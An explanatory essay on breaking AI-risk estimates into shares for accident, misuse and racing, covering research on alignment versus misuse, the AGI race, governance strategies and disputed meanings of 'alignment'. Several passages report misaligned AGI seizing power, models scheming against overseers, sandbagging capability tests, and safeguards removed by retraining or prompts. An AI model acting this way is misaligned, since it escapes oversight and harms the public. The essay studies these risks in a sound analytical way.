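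The two totals are equal only because of how this forecaster divides the 10%. Suppose three other people accept all six multipliers. An engineer puts eight of her ten percentage points on accidents, and a counter-terrorism officer puts eight of his ten on misuse. A sceptical colleague of the engineer thinks the total risk is only 1% but divides it in the same proportions as she does.

| Person | Accident | Misuse | Race | Total now | Under A | Under B |
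|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 8% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| Officer | 1% | 8% | 1% | 10% | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Sceptical colleague | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.80% | 0.63% |

The engineer wants open release, while the officer wants licensing and thinks open release would be worse than doing nothing. A survey that collected only total risk estimates would show the two in perfect agreement. It would also show a tenfold disagreement between the engineer and her colleague, although they rank the measures in the same order.

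### What the shares and the total each decide

Call a person's total risk T. The risk from one cause is T multiplied by that cause's share, and a safety measure multiplies it again by the effect multiplier. Adding up the causes gives

total after the measure = T × Σ(share × multiplier).

The sum is an average of the multipliers, weighted by the person's shares. For the engineer, licensing gives (0.8 × 3/4) + (0.1 × 1/3) + (0.1 × 5/3), or 0.80, and open release gives 0.63. Her colleague has the same shares and therefore the same two averages. T scales both results equally, so it can't change which is smaller.

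People can disagree about policy even when their estimates are closer than the engineer's and the officer's. If the race's share stays at 10%, open release does better than licensing until misuse accounts for about 21% of the total, after which licensing does better. So someone who puts misuse at 15% and someone who puts it at 25% would want opposite policies, though they might never notice in conversation that their estimates differ.

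The total risk someone estimates determines how large a drawback they would accept to reduce it. Open release removes 3.7 percentage points of risk by the engineer's estimate and 0.37 by her colleague's. If both think its drawbacks are as bad as one point of risk, she would accept them and he wouldn't. Drawbacks can also change which measure someone prefers. Suppose licensing has none and open release has drawbacks equivalent to half a point. Adding drawbacks to the remaining risk, the engineer still prefers open release, at 6.8 points against 8.0, but her colleague now prefers licensing, at 0.80 against 1.13. The shares determine the ranking when the measures are compared by risk alone or have equal drawbacks.

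Separating causes reveals a trade-off between two measures only if each is better than the other on some cause. If open release had cut misuse to a third, as licensing does, it would have been at least as good as licensing on every cause, and all three people would have chosen it regardless of their shares.

### Where the rule fails

The formula holds only if no catastrophe has two causes, so overlapping causes need a correction. It also fails for very large risks. Someone who gives misuse a 70% chance can't multiply it by 5/3, because the answer is 117%. Multiplying the odds instead gives about 80%, but then the total no longer cancels out.

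A multiplier can't represent a danger that the measure itself creates. Someone who thinks no state is racing would assign the race a zero share of the risk, and multiplying that by 5/3 still gives zero, even if licensing would start a race. If a measure adds a fixed half a percentage point of risk, the addition hardly matters to someone whose total is 10%, but it outweighs most of the benefits for someone whose total is 1%.

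A single piece of information can also change several shares at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that some risks may be anti-correlated, because learning that AI systems are unlikely to seize power could make catastrophic misuse more likely. An engineer who learned this might move several points from accident to misuse and change her preferred policy, even though she had learned nothing about licensing or open release.

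The formula also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. If the officer thinks an accident could end humanity while misuse would at worst kill millions, he should weight the two by severity before comparing measures. People may disagree about the multipliers, too. If the engineer doubts that open release would help terrorists at all, asking for her shares won't reveal that doubt.

### Does alignment make misuse easier?

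Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many alignment techniques make catastrophic misuse more likely. If they are right, alignment research may involve this kind of trade-off. Alignment here means the opposite of misalignment, though writers use the word in several ways. Their paper is mainly about future AGI, which they define as AI that surpasses people in virtually every kind of thinking, a more demanding definition than Google DeepMind's.

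The argument is that AGI would be dangerous whether or not it was aligned. A misaligned AGI would have a reason to take power and resources from people, because these are useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would put the same abilities at somebody's disposal. Friederich (2023) had already made the point about aligned AGI in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*. If an AGI does whatever its operators want, they could order it to help them set up a dictatorship. They couldn't carry out that plan with a system that ignored their orders.

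Both halves have critics. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin disputes the first, arguing that extreme power may be no more useful for most goals than a moderate amount, and that trying to seize it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people, and that companies have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. More resources always help with an open-ended goal like "maximise pleasure", but they soon stop helping with one like "have fun tonight". Another objection is that training may produce a bundle of competing habits instead of a single-minded planner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is so useful that AGI would probably learn it anyway, and that habits can include grabbing power. They concede that a system with limited goals might be misaligned and still pose less danger of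 a takeover.

One objection to the second half concerns whose goals an AGI serves. If it served the interests of every being that matters morally, it would have nobody left to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this as a point about definitions, so they don't claim that alignment must increase misuse. They reply that in practice, people with enough access to a system can use alignment techniques to change its goals. Whether alignment increases misuse therefore depends on how each technique works and who can use it.

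The most common safety techniques train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train it to give the kind that people prefer. In constitutional AI, another language model supplies the feedback. Developers usually aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. But a helpful and honest model is also more useful to someone planning an attack, and a small amount of further training can remove much of its harmlessness. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method also makes harmful systems easier to train.

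Representation engineering changes the activity inside a model, for example to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power, but it can also make a model less honest. At present, usually only the developer can do this, because it requires access to the model's internal workings. Some companies sell customers enough access to retrain a model, and anyone who can send a model messages can try to use them to bypass its safeguards. If the weights are published, anyone can use all three methods.

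Alignment research also aims for corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system after they have built it. Whoever gains control of a corrigible system can also redirect it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out a related trade-off. An AGI that firmly pursued its own goals could refuse to help a terrorist, but would be more dangerous if those goals were wrong. A more passive system would be less likely to take over but couldn't resist misuse.

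How much alignment increases the risk of misuse depends on what it is compared with. A future AGI with no alignment might be useless to a terrorist, so aligning it could make his success many times more likely. But companies already sell systems that follow instructions well. Compared with those, an improvement that made refusals harder to remove would lower the risk of misuse. Alignment research as a whole may therefore have increased misuse risk even if most of next year's research reduces it.

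An earlier exchange between philosophers was partly about which risk they were discussing. In 2024, Yum described "a broader conflict between alignment risk and misuse risk", and concluded that aligning AI systems would probably make people less safe overall. Yum's main target was Kirk-Giannini's work with Simon Goldstein on AI agents. Kirk-Giannini replied that the central claim of that work was that its approach would make a misalignment catastrophe less likely. Both could be right, because an approach that reduces the risk from misalignment could still raise the total risk if it increases the risk from misuse by more.

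Few of the people who warn about this trade-off want to stop alignment research. *Position* (2026), whose subtitle accuses alignment researchers of unintentionally building "a censor's toolkit", rejects a halt. It cites reports of people driven to suicide after talking to poorly aligned chatbots, and warns that models without safeguards would be easier for criminals to use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases misuse, depending on the size of the two effects.

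### Measures that might lower both risks

People could support a measure that lowers the risks of both misalignment and misuse without agreeing on how much each contributes to the total. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call social measures of this kind "uniform improvements". Their candidates include slowing competition between developers, having outsiders assess a system before its release, making companies liable for harm, and requiring sellers of computing power to check who their customers are. They see no clear reason to expect such a rule to increase one risk, even if it is very effective against the other.

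This is plausible for these two causes, but it may not hold if a third is added. In the invented example, licensing lowered accidents and misuse, so it would have looked like an improvement in every respect to anyone who left out the race. Slowing AI development in one country could have a similar side effect if a rival used the time to catch up.

Among technical measures, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. This does not directly help misusers, although a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to correct. They also favour AI control, which limits the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned, and suggest combining it with information about who is using the system and how. More generally, they want a programme of "worst-case AI safety" to find ways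 to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine control over a system's behaviour.

They also distinguish between two kinds of alignment. A dynamically aligned system keeps following its controllers as their goals change, which makes it a good tool for a long conspiracy. A statically aligned system shares their current goals but won't adopt new ones when they do. It would be harder to misuse, but it could become misaligned as people changed their minds. Friederich goes further and suggests that democracies might develop "unaligned symbiotic AGI" over generations, with academia and constitutional courts as partial models, so that no group could use it to concentrate power. This may appeal to people who think most of the risk comes from misuse, but those who think most of it comes from misalignment would presumably want to know what keeps such a system friendly.

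Recent experiments provide some evidence that one technique can reduce both misuse and misalignment. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tests a method that changes a trained model's behaviour while it is running. At a single setting, the method defended well against both misuse and several kinds of misaligned behaviour. Instructing the model to behave better did little or nothing for alignment. The method also made the model refuse more harmless requests and do somewhat worse at coding and using software tools, but it left the model's knowledge and mathematical ability largely intact.

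The results are evidence against the idea that every alignment technique makes misuse easier. But they are test scores for current models, and the paper warns that a model may detect when it is being tested and that existing tests may miss more realistic misalignment. The results also measure misuse by people outside the developer. A developer with bad intentions could presumably use a similar method to make a model more obedient.

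Better performance can also create a trade-off between accident risk and misalignment risk. A model that makes fewer factual errors should cause fewer accidents, but according to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), people who worry about takeover may not welcome the improvement unless it comes with specific safeguards.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think open weights may create a trade-off between misalignment risk and misuse risk in some realistic situations, though they are unsure how publishing the weights of the most powerful models would affect each. Publication helps both researchers and misusers, and it makes it harder to keep every copy of a model aligned. But it also prevents a few organisations from having powerful AI to themselves, and they consider such concentration a major source of misuse risk.

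A single figure for misuse can therefore hide a trade-off, just as a single total can. Suppose one person divides the 3% misuse risk in the invented example into 2% from terrorists and 1% from leaders who might use AI to seize power. If open release multiplies the terrorist risk by 2.25 and halves the risk from leaders, the misuse total rises to 5%, which gives the multiplier of 5/3. Someone who reverses the shares, with 1% for terrorists and 2% for leaders, gets a total of only 3.25%. The two people agree on the initial misuse risk and on how open release changes the risk from each group, but one concludes that it raises the misuse risk by two-thirds and the other by one-twelfth.

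### The case for racing and the case against

The dispute over whether a country should race to build AGI depends on similar distinctions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as putting speed ahead of other aims to build it before anyone else. They reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it could dominate everyone else; it matters enormously who that is, because an authoritarian state might use its lead to impose a permanent dictatorship; and other countries are already racing or soon will be.

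Three further arguments support this case. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so it would be better to have it sooner. Alignment researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their research, so slowing AI may also slow safety research. And if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, even a short lead could become decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a prominent version of the case in 2024, and the same year a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a recent statement by President Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

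On this view, racing may increase the risk of accidents, but it lowers the risk that a hostile state will dominate the world. Most of that benefit counts only if the definition of catastrophe includes loss of freedom as an outcome. The definition also has to distinguish domination by a rival from domination by one's own government, since winning the race might make the first less likely and the second more likely.

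Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race would increase several other dangers. They list five that could each kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral harm: takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of aligned AGI, a preventive war, a gradual breakdown of society, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Technical alignment alone would remove only the first. Preventing a war requires a political agreement, and a race leaves too little time for legislation and other social responses.

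They share Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concern about nuclear deterrence, and add that a government could put its weapons on hair-trigger alert if it believed, even mistakenly, that a rival had found its submarines and missiles. Autonomous weapons could also attack command centres very quickly, and commanders who relied on AI advice would have less time to notice an error.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the pace of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. A supporter of racing could answer that AI assistants will also double the pace of safety research, cancelling out this effect, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competitors to use most of that AI labour to make systems more powerful. They add that tests for dangerous abilities are of little use to a country under too much competitive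 pressure to stop when a system fails them.

Finally, they doubt that the winner would dominate. A country might need to be many steps ahead to do so, and a rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. If AI progress suddenly accelerated, the leading country might lose control of its own systems and so have no advantage to use.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise each stage of the argument as a game between two countries. The table shows one country's payoffs, and higher numbers are better.

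| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the extra risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, racing gives a country a better outcome whatever its rival does, although both countries would prefer that neither raced. Adding the risks makes a mutual race worse but doesn't remove the incentive to race. In the third row, racing is no better than restraint if the rival holds back, but it is better if the rival races, so a country would race if it saw even a small chance that its rival would. Only the last row gives a country a reason to hold back, so the case against racing depends on cooperation or deterrence having substantial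 benefits.

Even then, the answer depends on how likely the rival is to race. If that probability is q, holding back has an expected payoff of 5(1 − q), and racing has one of 3(1 − q) + q. Holding back is better if q is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the two-thirds threshold is just an illustration. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think that no rival is certain to do so and that racing would itself provoke others.

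All four rows also depend on the assumption that a country is better off if both countries race than if only its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If a mutual race were bad enough to score below zero, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival were racing. Two governments could therefore agree on every probability and still make opposite choices, because one considers foreign domination the worst outcome and the other considers extinction worse.

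### Arguments from 2026

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops this point with a model in which two states each decide whether to race or pause. C is how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be, compared with how good a safe victory would be. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone, while a pause is completely safe.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how the threshold works. Suppose the states are evenly matched, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventual victory, worth 0.5. A state that races alone has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise wins, so racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing alone stops being worthwhile once a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

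That threshold is very sensitive to the 15% figure. If racing carried a 5% risk, C would have to exceed 9. Roussel and colleagues derive the 15% from surveys such as the one by Grace and colleagues, but respondents to those surveys estimated how likely bad outcomes were overall, not how much of the risk came from racing. Treating the whole figure as the effect of racing assumes that a pause would remove all of that risk.

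In the full model, states near parity are under the most pressure to race. Pausing becomes easier if victory brings a smaller advantage, or if neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues think there is currently little room for a stable pause, but they expect that room to grow as people worry more about losing control. They quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objecting that if the United States paused alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence by investing more than $53 billion.

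Rendall and colleagues say that China as a whole doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. A company can be ambitious while its government is cautious, but a foreign government may find it hard to tell this from a national race. They add that AI ability is harder to measure than the number of missiles or planes, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. They also acknowledge that economic growth from AI could make countries less inclined to fight, and that AI could help monitor arms agreements. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to fire. Dung co-wrote this paper, the 2025 paper and the game model, so they don't count as three independent opinions.

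### Four national and international strategies

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four whole strategies, as the invented example compares two measures. They work in the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI. In their preferred strategy, governments build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide, and eventually use it to halt the most advanced work. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI development everywhere. Under a light-touch strategy, private companies continue with little interference. In the fourth strategy, rival states keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

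Barnett and Scher rate each strategy on loss of control, misuse, war, and bad lock-in. Bad lock-in means the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a global authoritarian regime.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
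| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt is at least as good as every alternative in every column, so anyone who accepted the ratings would rank it first on risk, whatever share they assigned to each of the four risks. Separating the risks does matter to the choice among the other strategies. The light-touch strategy does worse than the national project on misuse but better on war and lock-in. If we score Low as 1, Mid as 2 and High as 3, which Barnett and Scher don't do, both strategies total 10. The equal totals would hide a disagreement, because someone who mainly feared a terrorist with a bioweapon would choose the national project, while someone who mainly feared a war with China would choose the light touch.

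The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and they don't define the levels numerically, so a "High" for war doesn't necessarily mean the same probability as a "High" for loss of control. Their "misuse" category also includes accidental harm by careless people, some of which would count as accident in the invented example. Someone who defined misuse only as deliberate harm might rate the light touch less severely in that column.

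A supporter of the national project would probably also object to the lock-in column. It combines permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship with a power grab at home, and the main argument for racing is that it makes foreign rule less likely. If Barnett and Scher had rated the two risks separately, the national project might have scored better than the halt on one of them, which would have shown a trade-off between the two policies.

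The table also leaves out how hard each strategy would be to carry out. Barnett and Scher list this separately as a drawback of the halt and say that political will for one is currently lacking. Suppose a government believes that a successful halt would leave a 2% risk of catastrophe, a failed attempt 20%, and the light touch 12%. Attempting a halt would be less risky than the light touch only if its chance of success were above about 44%. Two people could accept every rating in the table and still disagree about attempting a halt because only one of them thinks a treaty with China is realistic.

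Barnett and Scher list other assumptions that readers might reject, including that alignment is hard, that defences against biological weapons will often fail, and that a superintelligence would probably be misaligned whichever country built it. If alignment proved easy, the national project's loss-of-control rating would fall, and it would matter much more which country won the race.

### How large the effects would need to be

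None of these arguments about alignment, racing or national strategy includes a measured multiplier for the risk of catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't estimate the size of the effects and call their conclusion "necessarily speculative", Barnett and Scher give ratings, and Roussel and colleagues assume their 15%. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues comes closer, because its experts rated each risk with and without practical precautions. Dividing the answer with precautions by the answer without them would give an estimated multiplier for the whole package, but not for any single precaution.

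A forecaster can work out how large the multiplier would have to be to change a decision, even if no one has measured it. Suppose an alignment technique halves the chance that AI systems deliberately cause human extinction, leaves unintentional extinction unchanged, and makes extinction through misuse more likely. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group's medians were 12% for intentional extinction by AI and 0.5% for extinction through misuse. The technique would remove 6 percentage points from the first risk, so it would reduce the group's total unless it multiplied the misuse risk by more than 13. The sceptics' medians were 0.02% and 0.03%, so the technique would remove only 0.01 points, and a one-third increase in the misuse risk would cancel that reduction.

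The calculation treats group medians as if they were one person's estimates, and the sceptics' figures are so small that slight changes to them would shift the sceptics' limit considerably. Still, if researchers found that the technique doubled the risk of misuse, the concerned group would have reason to use it and the sceptics to reject it, even if both accepted the finding.

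## Finding out what a disagreement is about

Two people can accept the same finding about a safety measure and still vote differently on it because they started with different estimates of the danger. When they argue about a real bill, they rarely know which of their beliefs causes them to disagree. They can find out by asking each other five questions in order.

| Question | What a difference in the answers means |
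|---|---|
| 1. Which harm, how much of it, and by what date? | They have been discussing different events and may not disagree yet |
| 2. How likely is it in total? | They expect different futures, so the same measure is worth more to one of them |
| 3. How does that risk divide among causes? | They fear different disasters and may rank measures differently even if their totals match |
| 4. By what factor would the measure change the risk from each cause? | They disagree about how the measure works |
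| 5. What costs would they accept for that reduction? | They expect different costs, or they care about the same costs to different degrees |

The order matters because each answer depends on the ones before it. "Misuse is 60% of the risk" has no definite meaning until both people agree on which outcomes count as the risk. The sceptics and concerned forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration shared a written definition, so their disagreement began at the second question. People who start with the fifth question tend to conclude that their opponent doesn't care about human life or progress, when they may actually disagree about timing.

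The fifth question should be asked in two parts. One person may oppose a bill because she expects it to delay new medicines by five years, while another may support it because he expects only five weeks. They disagree about facts. If both expect five years and only one thinks that is too long, they disagree about values, and more evidence about AI won't help.

### Doing without the disputed word

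People often get stuck at the first question because they don't notice that they are using a word in different senses. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a test for this in *Verbal Disputes*. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. His best-known example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Everybody agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, but they disagree about whether he went round the squirrel. He did if "went round" means that he was north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means that he was in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

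Chalmers suggests that the two sides stop using the disputed word and look for something they still disagree about. The new disagreement has to be part of the old one, so that settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original question too. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and they now have a clearer version of it. If they can't, it was probably verbal. If they state the new disagreement using another suspicious word, they can ban that as well. They can also replace "catastrophe" with two terms, catastrophe₁ for one person's meaning and catastrophe₂ for the other's, and ask whether they disagree about either.

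When Byrnes and Krueger tried doing without the word "accident", for example, they still disagreed about how much of the danger comes from incentives.

The test doesn't work for some basic words, because people can't state their disagreement without them. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral word is "good". If that word were banned, speakers could not state a real moral disagreement. Other disputes are verbal but still important. Whether a killing counts as murder affects what a court does, and whether an act counts as terrorism affects how the public reacts, even when everyone knows what happened. Likewise, a newspaper that called the hospital attack a "catastrophe" might win support for a law without telling readers anything new about the 60 deaths.

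### A worked conversation

Ruth and Colin advise a legislator on a bill that would stop companies from releasing their most powerful models until outside auditors approve them. Ruth says the bill is urgent because an AI catastrophe is quite likely, while Colin says a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

"Let's not say 'catastrophe', then," says Ruth. "I think there's a 20% chance that by 2100 AI will have killed a million people or permanently taken control of government from us." Colin says he meant everyone being dead by 2050, and he puts the chance of that at 0.5%. These two estimates don't contradict each other. Ruth and Colin agree to talk about at least a million deaths by 2050, which Ruth thinks is 8% likely and Colin thinks is 5% likely.

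"So you are worried," says Ruth.

"About terrorists," says Colin. "And your auditors won't stop them. They'll just download a model that nobody audited."

Ruth thinks many attackers would use the best product on the market, so making it safer would help. The table shows their risk estimates and effect multipliers, assuming each possible disaster has exactly one cause.

| | Ruth's risk now | Ruth's multiplier | Colin's risk now | Colin's multiplier |
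|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, including misaligned AI | 5% | 0.6 | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| Misuse | 2% | 0.8 | 4% | 1 |
| War between states | 1% | 1 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Total now | 8% | | 5% | |
| Total under the bill | 5.6% | | 4.8% | |

Ruth estimates that the bill removes 2.4 percentage points of risk, and Colin estimates that it removes 0.2. Both think that delaying useful products would be about as bad as half a percentage point of risk, so Ruth supports the bill and Colin opposes it.

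They still differ about the total, the shares and the multiplier for misuse. To see which difference matters, Colin can substitute Ruth's answers for his own one at a time and recalculate, using the same weighted average that ranks measures. With her total of 8%, the bill would remove 0.32 points, and he would still oppose it. With her shares it would remove 1.25 points, and with her multiplier for misuse it would remove 1 point, either of which would change his vote. Settling whether the total is 8% or 5% therefore wouldn't resolve their disagreement about the bill. They should instead find out how often attackers settle for a weaker model when the best one is hard to misuse, which is easier to investigate than the chance of a disaster by 2050.

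Ruth can do the same with Colin's answers, and no single one changes her vote. The bill removes 1.5 points with his total, 1.6 with his shares, and 2 with his multiplier. She would oppose it only if she accepted both his shares and his multiplier, which would bring the reduction down to 0.32 points. Colin's position therefore depends on his being right about both the shares and the multiplier.

### Three aims called "alignment"

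If Ruth and Colin had begun by agreeing that AI should be "aligned", they might have stopped there without learning anything. Chalmers notes that agreement can be verbal too, when people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that this often happens with "alignment". For any use of the word, they ask what is supposed to be aligned and with what, and they find three common answers.

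Under the ideal of task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers want. Under social judiciousness, it is misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful social trends, such as discrimination or addiction. Under takeover avoidance, it is misaligned if it works towards undesirable effects, and the main fear is that a future system will hide its aims until nobody can stop it. A program that recommends videos can meet the first standard because people click on what it shows them, but fail the second because they become addicted.

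Jha and colleagues' main example is the conflict over reducing a model's factual errors, or hallucinations. They say the conflict arises because the danger of takeover comes from a model's competence. A model with a more accurate picture of its situation might also be better at scheming against its overseers, or at deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Jha and colleagues don't measure this effect and leave it as a question for future experiments, so for now the example shows only that reducing hallucinations and preventing takeover could conflict.

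Another of their examples concerns chatbots that flatter their users. Training a chatbot to contradict users who have talked themselves into a false theory would protect them from becoming isolated in beliefs based on invented evidence. It would also give the company behind the chatbot more power to overrule what its users believe. People who share the fear that humans will gradually lose influence to AI could therefore disagree about the training, with some favouring it for the first reason and others opposing it for the second.

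Jha and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people who disagree about alignment actually disagree about values, or else share one large ideal that covers all three aims. They reply that no single ideal can cover conflicting aims. They also argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must find it implausible, which is a belief about facts. Both replies go too far. One ideal can include conflicting aims, as when a buyer wants a car that is both cheap and safe. And someone who gives takeover a 5% chance may still work on discrimination first because it is certain and happening now, which is partly a judgement about values.

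The second objection they consider is that the aims seldom conflict in practice. They concede that some projects, such as removing harmful material from training data, serve more than one ideal. Outside testing might too, but an auditor could check whether a model can copy itself when the people who ordered the audit were worried about racial bias. They say that anyone who claims the aims mostly fit together needs to argue for it. The claim that the aims often conflict also needs support, and nobody has counted how often they do.

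The third objection is that claims about a field need data. Jha and colleagues reply that researchers have to separate the ideals before they can measure conflicts between them. They cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own side. This citation pattern is evidence of two separate communities, but it doesn't show that their aims are incompatible.

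### Whether AI safety means only catastrophe

A narrow definition of AI safety can also divide researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice assume a narrower one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems. This makes work on bias, privacy or misinformation seem marginal.

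Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which meaning would serve people best, a method called conceptual engineering. They don't claim that the narrow usage is incorrect English. The boundaries of a field influence whose papers researchers read, who gets funding, and which experts politicians invite. A definition based on catastrophe would therefore exclude some people from consideration before anyone had compared the value of their work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think it hides how much the included and excluded work have in common. For example, researchers who look inside a model to explain its behaviour may help to reveal both deception, which worries people who fear takeover, and discrimination that the model's answers alone wouldn't reveal.

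They conclude that efforts to reduce harm should compete on their merits. This leaves open how a funder should compare a small chance of extinction with the certainty of unfair hiring. A funder who thinks future generations matter enormously might still spend nearly everything on preventing extinction. But she would have to defend that choice with probabilities and values, and couldn't just say that the other applicants work in a different field.

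Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the two groups of researchers to work more closely together, while Jha and colleagues want conferences to set up separate submission tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment. A conference could do both by accepting papers on any harm from AI and sending each one to reviewers who understand that harm. The proposals conflict only if separate tracks draw separate audiences, which could easily happen, judging by the citation study.

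### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some people who work on AI's present harms don't want those harms grouped with extinction because they expect extinction to take all the attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether it does in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

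Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

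The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase could be due to chance. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

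One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will seem to succeed by luck. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment instead found a rise of 0.11 points that was indistinguishable from zero.

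This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, at least immediately after they read a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one topic has to choose between superintelligence and hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported for political attention too, since attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown.

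People who want public support for AI policy may have a different reason to avoid talking about existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. So a campaign that led with extinction might win little support, even if it didn't reduce concern about present harms.

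### Agreeing without a shared theory

Ruth and Colin might also vote together while still disagreeing about who is likely to kill a million people. If Colin thought the delays were only as bad as 0.1 points of risk, his own 0.2 points would be enough for him to support the bill.

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called cases like this, in which people accept a decision for different reasons, "incompletely theorised agreements". One of his examples is people who agree to protect endangered species but hold very different theories about why. He also described people who agree on an abstract principle but not on what it requires in particular cases, as the drafters of a constitution often do. *Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied the idea to AI policy, proposing that researchers who emphasise near-term harms and those who emphasise long-term ones should work together on selected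 policies that would serve both, while keeping their separate views. Kasirzadeh's attempt to reconcile the two groups requires more agreement, because one side has to accept a theory about how present harms lead to existential ones.

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in full by Hoes and Gilardi, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In terms of the five questions, they agreed on an outcome, without a date, and on its importance, but not on its probability, its most likely cause or any measure against it. People who feared an engineered virus and people who feared a superintelligence could both sign.

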